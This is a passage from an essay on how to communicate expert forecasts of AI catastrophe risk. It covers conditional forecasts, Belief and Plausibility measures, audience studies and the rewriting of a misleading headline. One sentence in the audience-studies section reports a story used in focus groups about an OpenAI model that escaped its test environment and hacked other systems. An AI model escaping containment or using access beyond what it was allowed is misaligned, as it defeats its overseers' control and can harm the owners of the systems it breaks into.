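Reporting a disagreement without explaining it can confuse people. In one experiment described by Kause and colleagues, American students who saw two conflicting climate estimates tended to report the average. A reader who did this with 0.1% and 25% would settle on about 12.5%, which neither group of forecasters believes. In another experiment, students felt more certain about climate change after reading an article that explained why scientists disagreed than after reading one that only said they did. AI experts who publish the spread of their estimates should therefore explain the reasons for it. These results come from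 small groups of students, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with AI estimates.

### Forecasts that depend on policy

A conditional forecast can show how much difference a policy might make. Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance of catastrophe without mandatory safety tests and 5% with them, and thinks there is a 40% chance that governments will require the tests. Her overall estimate is:

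0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 5% = 11%

A lawmaker who hears only "11%" can't tell that the forecaster thinks the tests would cut the risk by two-thirds. He also can't tell whether a later fall to 8% means she thinks AI is safer or just expects governments to act.

The best recent forecasts don't yet give estimates conditional on specific policies. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about slow and rapid AI progress, which no single law controls. Forecasters would need to answer at least two questions for each policy, and a policy's adoption can still be a sign of danger as well as a protection against it. Reporters may also drop the condition, as happened with Christiano's coin flip. No experiment seems to have tested whether the public understands AI forecasts stated this way.

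### Earlier events and past scores

Forecasters can also publish estimates of events whose outcomes will be known much sooner than a catastrophe's. *a case for nuanced risk assessment* argues that much of these forecasts' value to policymakers comes from identifying what might happen before a catastrophe, and that the exact distribution of p(doom) estimates matters less.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast one such indicator, the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI. These reached nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI's figure for 2026 will give some early evidence about which forecast is closer, although losses can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

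Such questions need exact rules for what counts. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute correctly didn't count this, because the question covered only initial releases and the models were already out. But many people who remember only "a 50% chance of government restrictions" would think the event had happened.

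Once questions resolve, forecasters can publish their scores and earlier estimates together. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to make this possible by repeating questions. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the panel revisited a question from its first survey in 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040.

Publishing old forecasts can mislead readers, who may see a trend in the changes. Kause and colleagues describe experiments in which people shown a revised climate forecast took it as part of an upward or downward trend. If an expert's estimate rises from 5% to 10%, people may expect it to reach 15%, though the last change in a sound forecast doesn't predict the next one. Good scores for forecasts about cybercrime or mathematics also can't show that someone is right about extinction. The scores are still worth publishing, since a forecaster who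 has often been badly wrong about AI should have to explain why this estimate is better.

### Forecasts and recommendations

The German weather service has a good reason to keep forecasts separate from advice, since emergency managers start preparing at different probabilities. *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) describes a survey in which emergency managers read about a possible storm and said how likely it would have to be before they started to prepare. About 30% of them chose a 50% chance, and about 35% chose a 70% chance. A warning issued at one fixed level would come too early for some managers and too late for others. If the service gives a probability, each manager can apply their own threshold.

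The same applies to AI policy, where a cheap safeguard can be worthwhile at a lower risk than an expensive one. An expert who says only that "the risk is unacceptable" combines her estimate with her own judgment of how much risk people should accept. The public may still draw a conclusion from a numerical estimate, as it did with Hubinger's 10%.

Giving only a number also has a drawback, since people who saw a low chance of ice often failed to salt the road when they should have. Weather services avoid this in severe-weather warnings by describing the damage and telling people what to do. An AI expert can give her estimate and then, in a separate sentence, say what she would do about it and why.

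### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability can hide how little the forecaster knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes adding two numbers: belief, which measures the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility, which is what remains of 100% after subtracting the evidence that it won't.

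Lohn explains them with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three. How sure can you be of rolling a star?

- Only one side definitely has a star, so your Belief is 1/6.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.
- Four sides could have stars (the one you have seen and the three you haven't), so the Plausibility is 4/6.

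Unlike the other two numbers, the probability depends on assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Someone who gave each hidden side an even chance of having a star would get 5/12 instead of 1/3.

For AI, Lohn divides an expert's opinion into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). The three add up to 1. Then:

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N

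Probability = C/(C + N)

Many different opinions can produce the same probability. Lohn gives two possible readings of the 25% estimate from the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement.

| | C | N | I | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| 25% estimate, no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
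| 25% estimate, almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

On the first reading, the experts know everything relevant and think a catastrophe is fairly unlikely. On the second, they have almost no evidence either way and can't rule one out. A policymaker might respond to the first by weighing up safeguards and to the second by funding research.

The same method can change how a disagreement looks. The skeptics in that study gave a probability of 0.1%, 250 times lower than the other group's. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%, if the skeptics saw much more evidence against a catastrophe. But nobody asked the skeptics whether they did, and Lohn thinks the groups' written arguments suggest that their Beliefs did differ.

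Combining several experts' estimates is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, Lohn calculates a combined Belief of 32%, because each expert adds independent evidence. If they instead represent certainty that there is no danger, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the formula. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming, since an analyst who guesses what the experts meant could get almost any answer.

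The familiar words may make these numbers harder for lay readers to understand, though Lohn thinks they will help. Most people use "plausible" to mean "fairly believable", but here it means only "not ruled out". A newspaper could report the second reading of the 25% estimate as "AI catastrophe 99.7% plausible", while a skeptic could quote the 0.1%. Lohn acknowledges that high Plausibility figures might alarm policymakers into stronger action.

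There is no good evidence yet that the public would understand Belief and Plausibility. Lohn reports no test of the two measures on lay readers and says he has yet to see anyone apply them to AI risk. Kause and colleagues searched the climate literature in 2019 and found no experiments on how people respond to statements of deep uncertainty or ignorance.

Lohn's more practical suggestion is to also ask experts how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. They could answer in plain sentences. "We have little evidence that this will happen and little that rules it out" is probably clearer to most people than a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%.

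### How audiences have responded to AI risk

The few audience studies on AI risk have mostly tested arguments and themes. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke briefly, then answered questions and counterarguments, for about an hour in all. Roughly 180 people came, and the researchers could match completed before and after surveys for 89 of them.

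*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that respondents' average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after the event. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

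The event may well have changed some minds, but the audience chose to attend, there was no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote the study. Everyone also saw the same question in the same format, so the survey can't show whether a different format would have been clearer.

An AI Impacts poll of about 570 Americans, *what happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, comes closer to a test of formats. People gave their p(doom), read an argument about AI risk and gave it again. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range. Those with buttons gave substantially lower initial estimates. The pollsters suspect that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. In the Harvard survey, the lowest choice was "under 5%" and the middle one was 40% to 60%, which may have had the opposite effect.

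The argument that experts are worried did worst at raising people's estimates. One reader of the results suggested this was likely because the argument cited an expert estimate of around 5%. The median participant had started at 11%, so for many people the experts' number was reassuring. The pollsters call their work "small and scrappy", and participants seemed to find an argument that AI would contribute to music production about as compelling as the real arguments. The result still suggests that someone who quotes an expert estimate as a warning should first find out what the audience already believes.

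Campaigners have tested which messages persuade people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to pick the most and least compelling messages from sets of four. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in focus groups in July 2026, liberals found warnings from the heads of AI companies fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced those warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and many participants then found catastrophic risks plausible.

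These results may help campaigners choose a message, but a persuasive message can leave people with a poor idea of how likely a catastrophe is. One frightening incident could make people overestimate the risk as easily as a dry percentage could make them ignore it.

The table summarizes the evidence for each practice.

| Practice | Evidence from other subjects | Tests on AI estimates | Main cost or gap |
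|---|---|---|---|
| State the event, period and conditions | Good: people often misread percentages without them | Only of how experts answer surveys | Reporters cut the details |
| Explain where the number came from | Some, from climate research | None found | May sound less authoritative |
| Add a frequency ("1 in 10") | Mixed | Only of the answers people give | Suggests past cases that don't exist |
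| Use a standard verbal scale | Poor for words alone, better with numbers | None found | Too coarse for low risks |
| Give a range | Fairly good for trust | None found | Unclear what the ends mean |
| Show the experts' spread | Limited and mostly from students | None found | Readers may average the estimates |
| Give forecasts with and without a policy | Little about readers | None found | Readers may miss the condition |
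| Forecast earlier events and publish scores | Strong for training weather forecasters | Scores exist, but no test of readers | May say little about extinction |
| Separate forecast from advice | Good in weather decisions | None found | People may not know how to respond |
| Report Belief and Plausibility | No reader tests found | None found | Everyday meanings may mislead |

### Rewriting one sentence

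A writer who wants to improve the sentence "Experts say there is a 10% chance AI ends humanity" first has to find out which estimate it refers to. It could be Hubinger's personal view, the median answer to one of AI Impacts' questions in 2023, or an estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel.

The median expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Attributing the estimate to "experts" makes it sound like a consensus. Calling it the chance that AI ends humanity is wrong, because the panel's question also covered catastrophes that most people would survive. It is better to write "a tenth" for the death toll, because readers could confuse it with the probability if both were written as 10%.

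Next come the deadline, 2100, and the condition. The 10% applies only if AI progress is rapid, and with slow progress the median was 2%. Few readers will know what the panel meant by "rapid", so the writer should describe it. She can add frequencies with the same second number, and say that the estimates are judgments. The result is:

In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median estimate was 10% (10 in 100) if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, and 2% (2 in 100) if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. These figures are the experts' judgments, since there are no past cases to count.

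If there is room, a writer should add the range covering the middle half of the experts' answers. She should put any argument for regulation in a separate sentence.

The new version is about nine times as long as the original, which is too long for a headline. A shorter one could be "AI experts put risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid". This keeps the deadline and both conditions but leaves out the definition of a catastrophe, which has to come in the first paragraph. It also drops the claim that anyone on the panel was asked about the end of humanity.
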